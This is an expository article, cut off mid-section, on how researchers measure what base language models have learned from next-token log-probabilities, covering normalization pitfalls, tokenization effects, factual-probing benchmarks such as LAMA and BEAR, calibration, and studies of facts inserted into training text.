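# Measuring what a base language model has learned from the log-probabilities of chosen continuations

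## What a next-token log-probability is and how researchers read one

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of it. A base model has been trained only on this task, using a very large body of text, and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Researchers often study base models without having them write an answer. They choose a few possible continuations in advance (the target continuations), give the model a prompt, and look up the probability it assigns to each one. From those probabilities they infer what the model learned in training, such as a fact about geography or a stereotype about a group of people.

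### Tokens, the softmax and the chain rule

Each piece of text is a token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token often includes the space before the word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate a next-token distribution with the words "So long and thanks for". The model in their example assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". A real model assigns a nonzero probability to every token in a vocabulary of many thousands.

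The network first computes a raw score for each token, its logit, which can be any number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If z(i) is the logit of token i, then

P(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The log-probability is the logarithm of this, z(i) − log Σⱼ exp(z(j)). It is zero for a certainty and negative for everything else. In natural logarithms, which are the usual choice, a probability of 0.5 is −0.69 and a probability of 0.01 is −4.61.

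Many targets are longer than one token, and for these the chain rule of probability applies. The probability of a string is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. In the textbook example, once "all" has joined the text, "the" gets 0.77, so "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. For a prompt x and a target y made of tokens y₁ to yₘ,

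log P(y | x) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe how their evaluation library, lm-eval, computes the log-probability of a target given a prompt. The program joins the prompt and the target, drops the target's last token because nothing after it needs predicting, and runs the model once. One run is enough because the model makes a prediction at every input position, and the last m positions give the predictions for the m target tokens. The program looks up the log-probability of each target token and adds these values together. If several single-token targets share a prompt, one run covers them all.

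Researchers use this sum in three ways. The simplest is to score one token after a prompt, such as " Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is". They also score an answer of several tokens, such as "the Great Barrier Reef", and compare it with other answers to the same prompt. Finally, they score a whole sentence without a prompt, though usually after a start-of-text marker. Linguistic tests such as BLiMP work this way. BLiMP is a collection of sentence pairs that differ as little as possible, with one sentence acceptable and the other not. As *TokEval* (2026) describes the scoring, the model gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total.

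### Log odds, renormalized probability and candidate mass

A log-probability on its own is hard to interpret. Is −1.2 high for "Canberra"? It depends on how many other things could reasonably have come next, so researchers nearly always compare targets. With two targets a and b, the log odds are

log odds = log P(a | x) − log P(b | x)

A positive value means that a is more probable. For single tokens the softmax denominator cancels and the log odds are just the difference between two logits, which means that the rest of the vocabulary has no effect on them at all. With any number of targets, the candidate mass is their total probability, and the renormalized probability of one target is its share of that total:

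candidate mass = Σₖ P(aₖ | x)

renormalized probability of a = P(a | x) / candidate mass

In an invented example, a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.30 and Sydney 0.20 after "The capital of Australia is". With a badly formed prompt, after which the model would mostly produce a line break or another instruction, those probabilities fall to 0.003 and 0.002.

| Invented example | P(Canberra) | P(Sydney) | Log odds | Renormalized P(Canberra) | Candidate mass |
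|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed prompt | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Badly formed prompt | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.005 |

The log odds and the renormalized probability are identical in the two rows. Yet after the second prompt 99.5% of the probability lies on something other than the two cities, and the "60% Canberra" describes a corner of the distribution that the model would almost never reach. Only the candidate mass gives this away. (In the first row the other half of the probability needn't be a sign of trouble. The sentence could perfectly well go on "a planned city" or "not Sydney".)

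This happens with real models too. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, gave chat models a prompt that quoted a reading-comprehension question with lettered answers, including its instruction to reply A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many of a hundred readers would get the question right, and allowed the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On one item, Qwen3-4B put practically all its probability on "A", because it was about to answer the quoted question. The five permitted numbers had a total probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Renormalizing those probabilities still produced a forecast, but across three Qwen3 models the forecasts were no better than chance at ranking questions by whether the reader would get them right (an AUC of 0.49, where 0.5 is guessing). Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.62.

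A reading can still be informative when the candidate mass is low. Guo and colleagues also tested asking a model whether its own answer is true. The words "True" and "False" together held less than a ten-millionth of the probability on a typical trivia question, but the renormalized score still separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUC of 0.86. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) asked models whether various people, places and companies were real or fictional. The median candidate mass, which they call anchor mass, was below 0.05 for most of their prompt wordings, but the renormalized readings correlated at 0.974 with the results they got when the models wrote answers and another model graded them.

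Raising the candidate mass can even lower accuracy. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found that listing the options in the prompt, along with one worked example, raised the mass to nearly 100% for every model they tried. But two of the base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, were most accurate on the bare question, where the mass was lowest, probably because the bare question looked most like ordinary text.

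So candidate mass is most useful as a warning. When it is tiny, the researcher should find out what the model was going to write instead, and check the reading against an outside standard before trusting it. Some researchers also set a minimum candidate mass. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how models pick "random" numbers, excludes from its main analysis any case where the valid answers have a total probability below 0.10.

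### Answers of different lengths

Every additional token adds another negative number to the sum, so long answers tend to lose to short ones whatever their merits. The usual correction is length normalization, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens:

normalized score = log P(y | x) / m

In another invented case, one answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, and its rival is a single token with probability 0.30. The summed log-probability is −0.69 − 0.92 = −1.61 for the long answer and −1.20 for the short one, so the short answer ranks higher. The mean per token is −0.80 for the long answer and still −1.20 for the short one, so the long answer ranks higher. Both rankings are valid because they measure different things. The sum reflects how likely the model is to write the whole answer (0.20 for the long one, 0.30 for the short one), while the mean measures how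 predictable each token was on average.

Using the mean log-probability per token can overcorrect for length. Once a model has produced the first half of a rare word, the second half is often close to certain, which raises the mean whether or not the word fits the context. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports an example in subject-verb agreement. When the singular verb took two tokens and the plural took one, the singular had the higher mean at every stage after early training, whichever form was grammatical.

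lm-eval can also divide the log-probability by the number of bytes instead of tokens, so that the score no longer depends on how a particular model splits text into tokens. Another method subtracts the answer's log-probability after an empty or neutral prompt, leaving how much the question raised it. Researchers have used this partly to counter surface form competition, in which different wordings of the same answer split its probability. *OLMES (2024)*, a proposed standard for evaluations, picks a correction for each benchmark, and uses none where the answers are "yes" and "no" or where the target stays the same and only the prompt changes.

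### Spaces and the ends of words

A stray space at the end of a prompt can make a log-probability misleading. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are you going to finish that?* that the procedure for building a token vocabulary conventionally splits text just before each space, so a word's token can begin with a space but never ends with one. In training, the city's name therefore nearly always appears as " Canberra", with the space included. That token fits after the prompt "The capital of Australia is". If the prompt already ends with a space, the token no longer fits, and the researcher instead reads the log-probability of "Canberra" without its space, in a position where it hardly ever appeared in training.

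Xu and colleagues measured the same effect on a word split in the middle. They gave a small Llama model the text "natural language processin" and found that the probability of "g" was 0.002, although no other letter makes sense there. In the model's training text, "processing" had always been one token, so the split was evidence of a different word. The full string was about 30 million times less probable when split at that point than when tokenized whole.

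The standard precaution is to end the prompt on a complete word and put the space at the start of the target. lm-eval automatically moves trailing spaces from the prompt to the target. Where it isn't obvious which form a model will use, such as at the start of a chatbot's reply, Ansari reads both "17" and " 17" and adds their probabilities. Reading only one gives a plausible but wrong number. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) points out that, with adding, an option with two spellings at 0.25 each scores higher than an option with one spelling at 0.40, even though a model that always writes its most probable token would write the second option.

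Leading spaces also leave the end of a word unmarked. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) gives the example "I was a matron in France". The word "matron" consists of the tokens " mat" and "ron", so the probability of " mat" includes every case where the word turns out to be "matron". "Matron" can therefore never be more probable than "mat", even though it fits the sentence better, and the probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than one. Numbers have the same problem, since "1" is the beginning of "17". To correct for this, Ansari multiplies each number's probability by the probability that the model stops there.

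### What the number estimates in base and instruction-tuned models

Pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, adjusts the network so that it gives as much probability as possible to whichever token really came next in the training text. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, spells out the ideal result. A model with unlimited flexibility would do best by reproducing the frequencies in its data:

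P(next token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

If 30% of the occurrences of "The capital of Australia is" in the training text continued with " Canberra", the ideal probability for " Canberra" would be 0.30. Real models match the training frequencies only some of the time. Izzo compared the Pythia models, a family of base models with public training data, against the actual counts on a sample chosen to cover strings of many lengths and frequencies. The match was almost perfect for about a fifth of the sample and generally improved with model size, but there was a long tail of contexts where the model and the counts differed a lot. Most prompts that researchers write never occurred in the training data, so the model has to generalize from similar text.

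A base model's log-probability is an estimate of how likely a piece of text is to come next, and people write for many reasons. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, note that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the error. A base model that continues "Answer:" with the wrong option may be predicting a page like that. The paper is about tests of reasoning, but its argument also applies to log-probabilities. A probability of 0.20 on Sydney could come from a false association or from how often people make that mistake in writing.

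An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on pairs of requests and good responses. Each pair is wrapped in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for the user's turn and the assistant's, and the model is trained to predict only the response tokens. It still outputs next-token probabilities, but in its training the text after the marker that opens the assistant's turn was always a good response, so a reading there estimates what an assistant would say. For the same reason, the template has to suit the model. *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, tells users to send raw text without a template for readings of this kind, because the role markers distort the probabilities.

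A base model and its instruction-tuned version can assign very different probabilities. Ansari compared 15 base models with their instruction-tuned versions on requests for a random number. The base models continued a short list of questions and answers, and the tuned ones completed a reply that already began "Answer:". Tuning made the probabilities less even in all 15 pairs. For numbers from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's gemma-3-4b was fairly close to uniform, while the tuned version gave 17 a probability of 1.000.

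Post-training can also make a model less well calibrated on factual questions. *The Alignment Paradox (2026)* tests base models and their post-trained versions on more than 22,000 factual queries and measures calibration error, roughly the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Post-training raised the error in Mistral-Nemo-12B from 0.017 to 0.264. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts (2025)* finds that base models are well calibrated when they answer immediately, and that post-trained models are often overconfident. These results are a reason to use the base model when its probabilities will be read as measures of confidence.

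### Why researchers read probabilities instead of answers

A base model may respond to a question with three more questions, or with the rest of an imaginary web page, so grading its written output mixes up what it has learned with whether it happened to answer. *Cognitive Training for Language Models* (Hongler, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in favor of log-probabilities, which are well defined for any model and any string, whether or not the model can follow an instruction. Log-probabilities also don't depend on the settings used to pick tokens during generation.

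The other advantage of a log-probability is that it is graded, so it can show Canberra gaining on Sydney during training long before it overtakes, while a written answer shows only which city the model named. It can also pick up differences too small to show in samples. Hongler and colleagues point out that it takes about 1/P attempts to see a continuation with probability P, so a target with probability 0.002 would turn up about once in 500 samples, and a long sentence might never appear. Reading the probability directly takes one run of the model. Researchers can also hold the target fixed and change the prompt. In one of their examples, Hongler and colleagues compare the log-probability of the same statement after "The following statement is true" and after "The following statement is false", and take the difference as a sign of which the model favors.

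These measurements require access to the model's log-probabilities. Many companies' interfaces return only the generated text, as Biderman and colleagues complain, and few companies offer their base models to the public at all, so this research relies heavily on models with downloadable weights.

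## Facts read from unfinished sentences

LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis) was the first widely used test of how many facts about the world researchers could read from a language model's probabilities. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* Each fact in LAMA has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, born-in and Florence. Each relation has a handwritten template, such as "[S] was born in [O]" for birthplaces. The program fills in the subject, leaves the object blank and looks up the model's probability for each of about 21,000 candidates, the tokens that all the tested models have in common. The model gets the fact right if the true object is the most probable candidate. LAMA excludes objects longer than one token because scoring them would have required extra settings, such as length normalization, that could obscure the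 result.

The strongest models in the study were two sizes of BERT, a masked model rather than a base model. A masked model is trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides, so the blank can be anywhere in the sentence. On about 34,000 facts from the public database Wikidata, BERT-large ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time. A conventional system scored 33.8% by extracting facts from sentences known to state them, with generous help in matching names. Transformer-XL, which reads from left to right as a base model does, scored 18.3%, though it was trained on far less text.

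The log-probabilities also show how strongly the model prefers its first choice, which these scores leave out. After "Adolphe Adam died in", BERT-large gave Paris −0.5 and London −3.5, or probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.03. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, it gave Rome −1.8, Florence −1.8 and Naples −1.9. Florence is correct, but Rome ranked slightly higher, so the answer counts as wrong in LAMA. The three numbers suggest that the model had narrowed the answer down to an Italian city and had almost no preference among them. In general, the higher the log-probability of BERT's first choice, the more often that choice was correct.

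Petroni and colleagues described their scores as a lower bound on what the models have learned, since a different wording might elicit a fact that the template did not. They also warned that BERT could answer correctly only because it had learned which names tend to appear together.

### Wording and frequent answers

The wording of the unfinished sentence matters a good deal. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of DirectX, a Microsoft product. After "DirectX is developed by", BERT assigns Intel a log-probability of −1.06 and Microsoft −2.21, making the wrong company about three times as probable. After "DirectX is created by", Microsoft is slightly more probable, at −2.23 against −2.30 for Intel. Jiang and colleagues collected alternative wordings from Wikipedia sentences and by translating templates into German and back. Choosing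 the best wording for each relation raised the accuracy of BERT-base, the smaller model, from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several wordings raised it to 39.6%.

*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) argued that the better wordings mostly produced better guesses rather than retrieving more knowledge. When BERT was tested on where people worked, the template "x used to work in y" gave 11% accuracy and "x was born in y" gave 40%. The second template is about birthplace, so its higher score is unlikely to come from being a better question about work. The words that BERT tends to produce after "was born in" matched LAMA's list of workplaces more closely.

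Guessing worked on LAMA because some answers are much more common than others. In the native-language relation, more than half of the answers are "French". A program that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation scores 22.0%, which makes BERT-large's 32.3% much less impressive. When Jiang and colleagues computed accuracy separately for each answer and then averaged the results, that program's score fell to 2.2%.

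Cao and colleagues built a second set of facts with the same relations, in which each answer to a relation occurs equally often. BERT-large's accuracy fell from 30.4% on the original facts to 16.5% on the new ones. The five most common answers in each relation covered only 8% of the new facts, but BERT still gave one of its five most common predictions for 52% of them. Cao and colleagues also hid the subject, leaving only "[MASK] was born in [MASK]". In more than half of the relations, the distributions of predictions with and without the subject had a correlation above 0.6. Guessing may not account for the whole drop in accuracy, because balancing the answers also brings in rarer ones that BERT may not have learned. But the results with hidden subjects are hard to explain unless BERT was guessing.

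Irrelevant words could also make the predictions worse. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) put a misleading word before questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can [MASK]", and separately inserted negations into the templates. According to a review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), BERT's accuracy drops steeply under such changes. A high score on LAMA's simple sentences therefore shows little about how firmly the model prefers the right answer when the surrounding text suggests a different one.

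### Ranking whole statements

Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) introduced *BEAR*, a later benchmark that tries to fix these problems and also works with base models. They report that the tokenizer of RoBERTa, another masked model, splits 88% of country names into several tokens, and that the single-token rule would discard 63% of LAMA's facts for that model. They also found that "Antarctica" was the answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents, because the sample included many small islands. After "Germany shares a border with", LAMA accepts Poland but marks Denmark wrong.

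BEAR uses a fixed list of possible answers for each relation and writes out a complete statement for each one. A base model scores a statement by the summed log-probability of its tokens, and the statement with the highest score is the model's answer. This is statement ranking, which other researchers have since applied to 95 models. In the paper's illustration, the scores are:

- "The capital of Uganda is Kampala." −6.2
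- "The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan." −7.1
- "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu." −8.4
- "The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires." −9.8

The sentence with "Kampala" has the highest sum. The words "The capital of Uganda is" contribute the same amount to all four sums, so the sums differ only in the log-probabilities of the city and the full stop after it. If the template puts the answer first, as in "Kampala has its governmental seat in Uganda", the sum combines the log-probability of starting a sentence with "Kampala" and the log-probability of the remaining words given that start. The first part favors names that often begin sentences, whether or not the statement is true.

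The benchmark has 7,731 facts in 60 relations. Within a relation every answer is correct equally often, so always giving the same answer scores no better than chance, which is 4.7% overall. Wiland and colleagues also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as "Apple Watch" for a question about its maker. They wrote three templates for each relation and averaged the results.

Among the base models, the smallest GPT-2 scored 13.5%, OPT-30B 47.9%, Mistral-7B 65.4% and Llama-2-13B 66.9%. Larger models did better within nearly every family. Wording still affected the accuracy of some models. On the capitals relation, the smaller BERT's accuracy fell by about 80% when the template changed from "The capital of [X] is [Y]" to one about the seat of government, while the Llama 2 models' accuracy did not fall. Summing the log-probabilities gave better results than averaging them per token,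 another case of length normalization overcorrecting.

A BEAR score has the same limitation as any measurement restricted to a list. It shows that the model ranks Kampala above the other listed capitals, but not that the model would write "Kampala" if left to continue the sentence. The advantage is that the result doesn't depend on whether the model would otherwise have continued with "a city of" or "located on".

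A model may also answer wrongly simply because its training text never contained the fact. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how training examples affect predictions, therefore uses only those BEAR facts whose subject and object occur together at least ten times in the training corpus. That leaves 3,221 of the 7,731 facts for a model trained on Wikipedia and 601 for one trained on part of Common Corpus. The study also counts a fact as learned only if the right answer ranks first under all three templates. Experimenters who insert facts into the training text themselves already know that the text contains them.

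### Are the probabilities calibrated?

BEAR reports only which statement scored highest. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) examines whether the size of the lead indicates how likely the answer is to be correct. It converts the scores for each question into probabilities that sum to 1 and uses the highest as the model's confidence. In the Uganda example, the probabilities are 0.65 for Kampala, 0.26 for Bandar Seri Begawan, 0.07 for Thimphu and 0.02 for Buenos Aires. If the model is calibrated, answers given with a confidence of 0.65 should be right 65% of the time.

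They compared this with other measures of confidence, two of which worked well. One is the margin between the top two shares, which is 0.38 in the example. The other uses five wordings of the statement. It adds up the winning answer's share from each wording where that answer came first, then divides the total by five. If Kampala came first in three wordings, with a share of 0.65 each time, the confidence would be 0.39.

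To calculate the calibration errors in the table, Kissling and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence and divided them into 20 groups of equal size. They consider an error below 0.1 good.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Error, winner's share | Error, margin | Error, five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opt-125m | Base | 15.6% | 0.299 | 0.153 | 0.116 |
| opt-6.7b | Base | 42.8% | 0.154 | 0.069 | 0.024 |
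| gemma-7b | Base | 62.4% | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 62.2% | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| gemma-3-12b | Instruction-tuned | 53.9% | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 |
| BERT-large | Masked | 19.3% | 0.452 | 0.302 | 0.198 |

The winning answer's share of the probability usually overstates the chance that it is correct. For OPT-6.7B, using five wordings instead of one cuts the error from 0.154 to 0.024, which suggests that much of the overconfidence comes from relying on a single wording. An answer that wins under "The capital of Uganda is" but loses under a paraphrase deserves less confidence than its share under either wording. The table doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning, because the base and tuned models come from different generations or families.

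Confidence also depends on the list of answers. If Buenos Aires were the only alternative to Kampala, Kampala's share would be 0.97 instead of 0.65, with no change in the model. Kissling and colleagues varied the number of options and found that short lists gave poor calibration, particularly in small models. For the larger base-style models, calibration error stopped falling at about 15 to 20 options. They warn that their error values are unlikely to carry over to settings without a supplied list.

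They also tried adding words of doubt or certainty to the statements. "Possibly" reduced overconfidence fairly consistently. But in two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, "certainly" also reduced it, though it should have the opposite effect. So researchers can't treat a statement's log-probability as a report of belief that they can adjust by adding an adverb.

### How much of a reading is frequency?

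A balanced answer list keeps a model from scoring well by always naming the same city, but it doesn't take frequency out of the probabilities. A famous name starts with an advantage after almost any prompt. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, measured how far simple statistics of this kind can predict a model's log-probabilities for ordinary words. They used three:

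- the frequency of the word
- its n-gram probability, which is how often it follows the words just before it (here the previous four)
- the similarity in meaning between the word and its context

Together, the three statistics explained up to 98% of the variance in log-probability in a regression fitted to more than 1,400 saved copies of language models. The copies came from different points in training, and the models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters.

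The figure peaked at between 86% and 98%, depending on the model, early in training, when the models were mostly reproducing word frequencies. It then fell, most in the largest models, but never went below 50% after the first few dozen steps. Even at the end of training, word frequency had an effect beyond what the n-gram probability captured.

Michaelov and colleagues' study shows that a raw log-probability contains a large component unrelated to the fact being tested. Subtracting the answer's log-probability after a neutral prompt removes some of it. The study doesn't show, however, that frequency accounts for 98%, or even 50%, of a BEAR score. Its test words came from ordinary web sentences with no capital letters after the first word, which excludes "Canberra", "Kampala" and nearly every other answer in BEAR. Much of the variance also comes from differences between very common and very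 rare words, while a factual test compares words of one kind, such as capitals, after the same prompt. And n-gram statistics can include the fact itself. "Capital of Australia is Canberra" is a five-word sequence, so a model that had learned the fact from that exact phrase would look, in the regression, like a model following n-gram statistics.

Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested more directly whether fame leads models to choose wrong answers. They gave 22 downloadable models questions with lettered answers and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D. They measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and changed the wrong options while keeping the question and the right answer the same. In one example, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct answer, the less famous Marie de' Medici, but its probability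 for Marguerite was 0.276, barely above the 0.25 of a random guess.

Their strongest figures come from a setting in which all three wrong options are more popular than the right one. On 874 multi-step questions, the correlation between being right and choosing a popular option averaged −0.86. In a follow-up with five models, 99.8% of the errors were more popular options. But the design practically guarantees both results, because every wrong answer is a more popular option. A model that picked letters at random would also show a negative correlation.

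Accuracy is the better guide, and it hardly changed. Llama-3-8B scored 44.9% with randomly chosen wrong options, 45.5% when all of them were more popular than the right answer, and 44.9% when all were less popular. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.0%, 42.0% and 41.8%. With one very famous wrong option and two moderately famous ones, accuracy fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in the four models for which the paper gives details. Several commercial models, which Abdallah and colleagues judged by their written choices, also lost 6 to 7 points when all the wrong options were popular. Popularity therefore seems to cause some wrong answers, but far fewer than the correlations suggest. The study also doesn't show how much fame affects the completion of an unfinished sentence, because its targets are letters, which are equally common whoever they stand for, while in a completion the famous name is the target.

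### Base and instruction-tuned models on the same facts

Most people now use instruction-tuned models, so it matters whether these models can still supply the facts that their base models can. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version while preparing for a competition in extracting facts from models without outside sources. For 100 places and bodies of water with known areas, they gave the base model unfinished sentences such as "The area of X is". They asked the instruction-tuned version the same questions in its chat format, then gave it the unfinished sentences too. Each model answered 8 to 12 times per wording, and its most frequent answer counted as correct if it was within 5% of the true area.

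| Model family | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | At least one correct sample, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 |

The chat format doesn't explain the whole difference, because the tuned gemma-3-27b still scored 0.58 when given the base model's own prompt (third column). But the gap between base and chat was only 0.08 in gemma-2-27b and Mistral-Nemo, so the loss seems to depend on how a particular model was tuned. The full competition system showed a similar split. Changing only the weights lowered the official score by 0.085 for both Gemma 3 models, by 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo and not at all for gemma-2-27b.

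These scores come from sampled answers rather than log-probabilities. Sampling suits the task because any number within 5% is correct, so using log-probabilities would mean adding up the probabilities of a great many strings. Khalil and Mourad also tried several wordings and reported the best one for each model, chosen on the same 100 questions used for scoring. As they note, this makes all the scores a little too high, and it raises them most where results vary most between wordings.

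They write that the tuned gemma-3-27b "forgot facts it learned". The evidence doesn't go that far. An answer with a probability of 0.05 fails to appear in ten samples about 60% of the time, so a missing answer may only have become less likely. Tuning also tends to concentrate probability on fewer answers, as Ansari found with random numbers, and a model that gives the same answer ten times has only one chance to be right. This could lower the share of questions with at least one correct sample even if nothing was lost. (The tuned figures in that column also come from the chat format, so the prompt changed along with the weights.)

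Concentration alone wouldn't change which answer is most frequent, though. The most frequent answer was right much less often after tuning, so the ranking of answers did change. The safer conclusion is that the tuned Gemma 3 models became less likely to produce these facts. Sampling can't show whether the facts are still somewhere in the network.

### Facts that a model encodes but rarely produces

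Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts of this kind, which they call hidden knowledge. Their definition of knowledge starts from a score that ranks possible answers to a question. They pair every correct answer, including different wordings of it, with every plausible wrong one, and count how often the correct answer has the higher score:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

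A value of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one. In principle K is also an average over different wordings of the question, but the experiments used a single wording to save computation. Because the definition works with any score, researchers can use it to directly compare what they can read from a model's output with what they can read from its internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output.

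Three of the scores use output probabilities. The first is the probability of the answer given the question, and the second is that probability normalized for length. The third, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when it is shown a proposed answer and asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether the answer is correct, using the model's activations after it has read the question and the answer.

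The study covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, all instruction-tuned. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it hadn't come up, and had another language model mark them. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma-2-9B gave these scores:

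| Answer | Correct? | Answer probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Across all the questions, the probe gave a higher K than any of the output scores for every model and every relation. Its K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A model may therefore not have forgotten an answer that is missing from ten samples.

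P(True) was the best of the output scores throughout, so some of what the models fail to write can still be recovered from their token probabilities. Such scores are less reliable for some kinds of fact than for others. Khalil and Mourad checked answers from their instruction-tuned system with a similar score, the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". It separated right from wrong answers very well for award winners (an AUC of 0.931) but did worse than chance for countries that share a border (0.450).

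The probe may add knowledge as well as reveal what the model has. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 separate questions with labeled answers and took care to exclude the facts in the test, so it can't have memorized who makes the Volvo B58. It could still have learned what correct answers tend to look like, an advantage the untrained output scores lack. For example, product names often contain the maker's name. A classifier that had learned only this would rank "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every other answer to the Volvo question, even with no information about buses. Wiland and colleagues removed such names from BEAR for the same reason.

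*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output. On a controlled task in which models judged whether an item was valid, the study ranked items by the difference between the logits for "YES" and "NO". A probe improved on this ranking by 0.076 in a model with 0.6 billion parameters and by only 0.008 in one with 8 billion. Even when the ranking was nearly right, the models often gave the wrong verdict because their threshold for saying "YES" was off. In the more usual setting, where models generate answers, a classifier using ten surface features of the answer matched or beat the probes on new data.

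The threshold problem can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on how answers rank against one another. The surface features could explain part of it. To measure how much, researchers could train a second classifier on the same labeled examples, using only the text of the question and answer. They would then count as hidden knowledge only what the probe gets right beyond what this classifier gets right. Testing base models alongside the tuned ones would show whether the gap already exists after pretraining.

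## Facts and beliefs planted in training

It is often hard to find out whether a model's training text contained a particular fact. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, point out that few training corpora record what each passage mentions, and that a search for "Buffalo Bills" can miss passages that call the football team "Buffalo" or "the team". Many researchers therefore invent facts and add them to the training text. They then know what the model was trained on, how often and at which step, and can check the log-probabilities before and after that training.

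Gottesman and colleagues used real facts instead, labeling the mentions of entities throughout English Wikipedia, pronouns included, before training 12 base models on it. Given completion prompts such as "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network", the models answered 7.4% of questions correctly overall, and 66% where the subject and the answer often appeared together. In such a study, the experimenter can't choose how often each fact appears, as they can with invented facts. Frequent facts are also facts about famous things, which differ from obscure ones in many other ways.

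### What one encounter with a fact does

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as a "Zorgon-Calidus government" on Mars. They resumed training from copies of OLMo, a base model with public training data, saved partway through pretraining, and mixed in the passages. Forty of the passages appeared once. Another 40 appeared ten times in identical words, at intervals of 100 training steps, and the last 40 appeared ten times in different paraphrases. Training then continued on ordinary text.

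Each passage came with 15 unfinished sentences, or 1,800 in all, and each sentence had a short target phrase to complete it. There were five sentences at each of three distances from the original wording:

- The first kind repeated the passage exactly, as in "underwent significant political reform under", with the target "Zorgon's leadership".
- The second kind paraphrased it, as in "experienced substantial political transformation during", with the same target.
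- The third kind required the model to combine several sentences of the passage. One of these described a historic agreement with "one of Mars' moons, namely", and the target was "Deimos".

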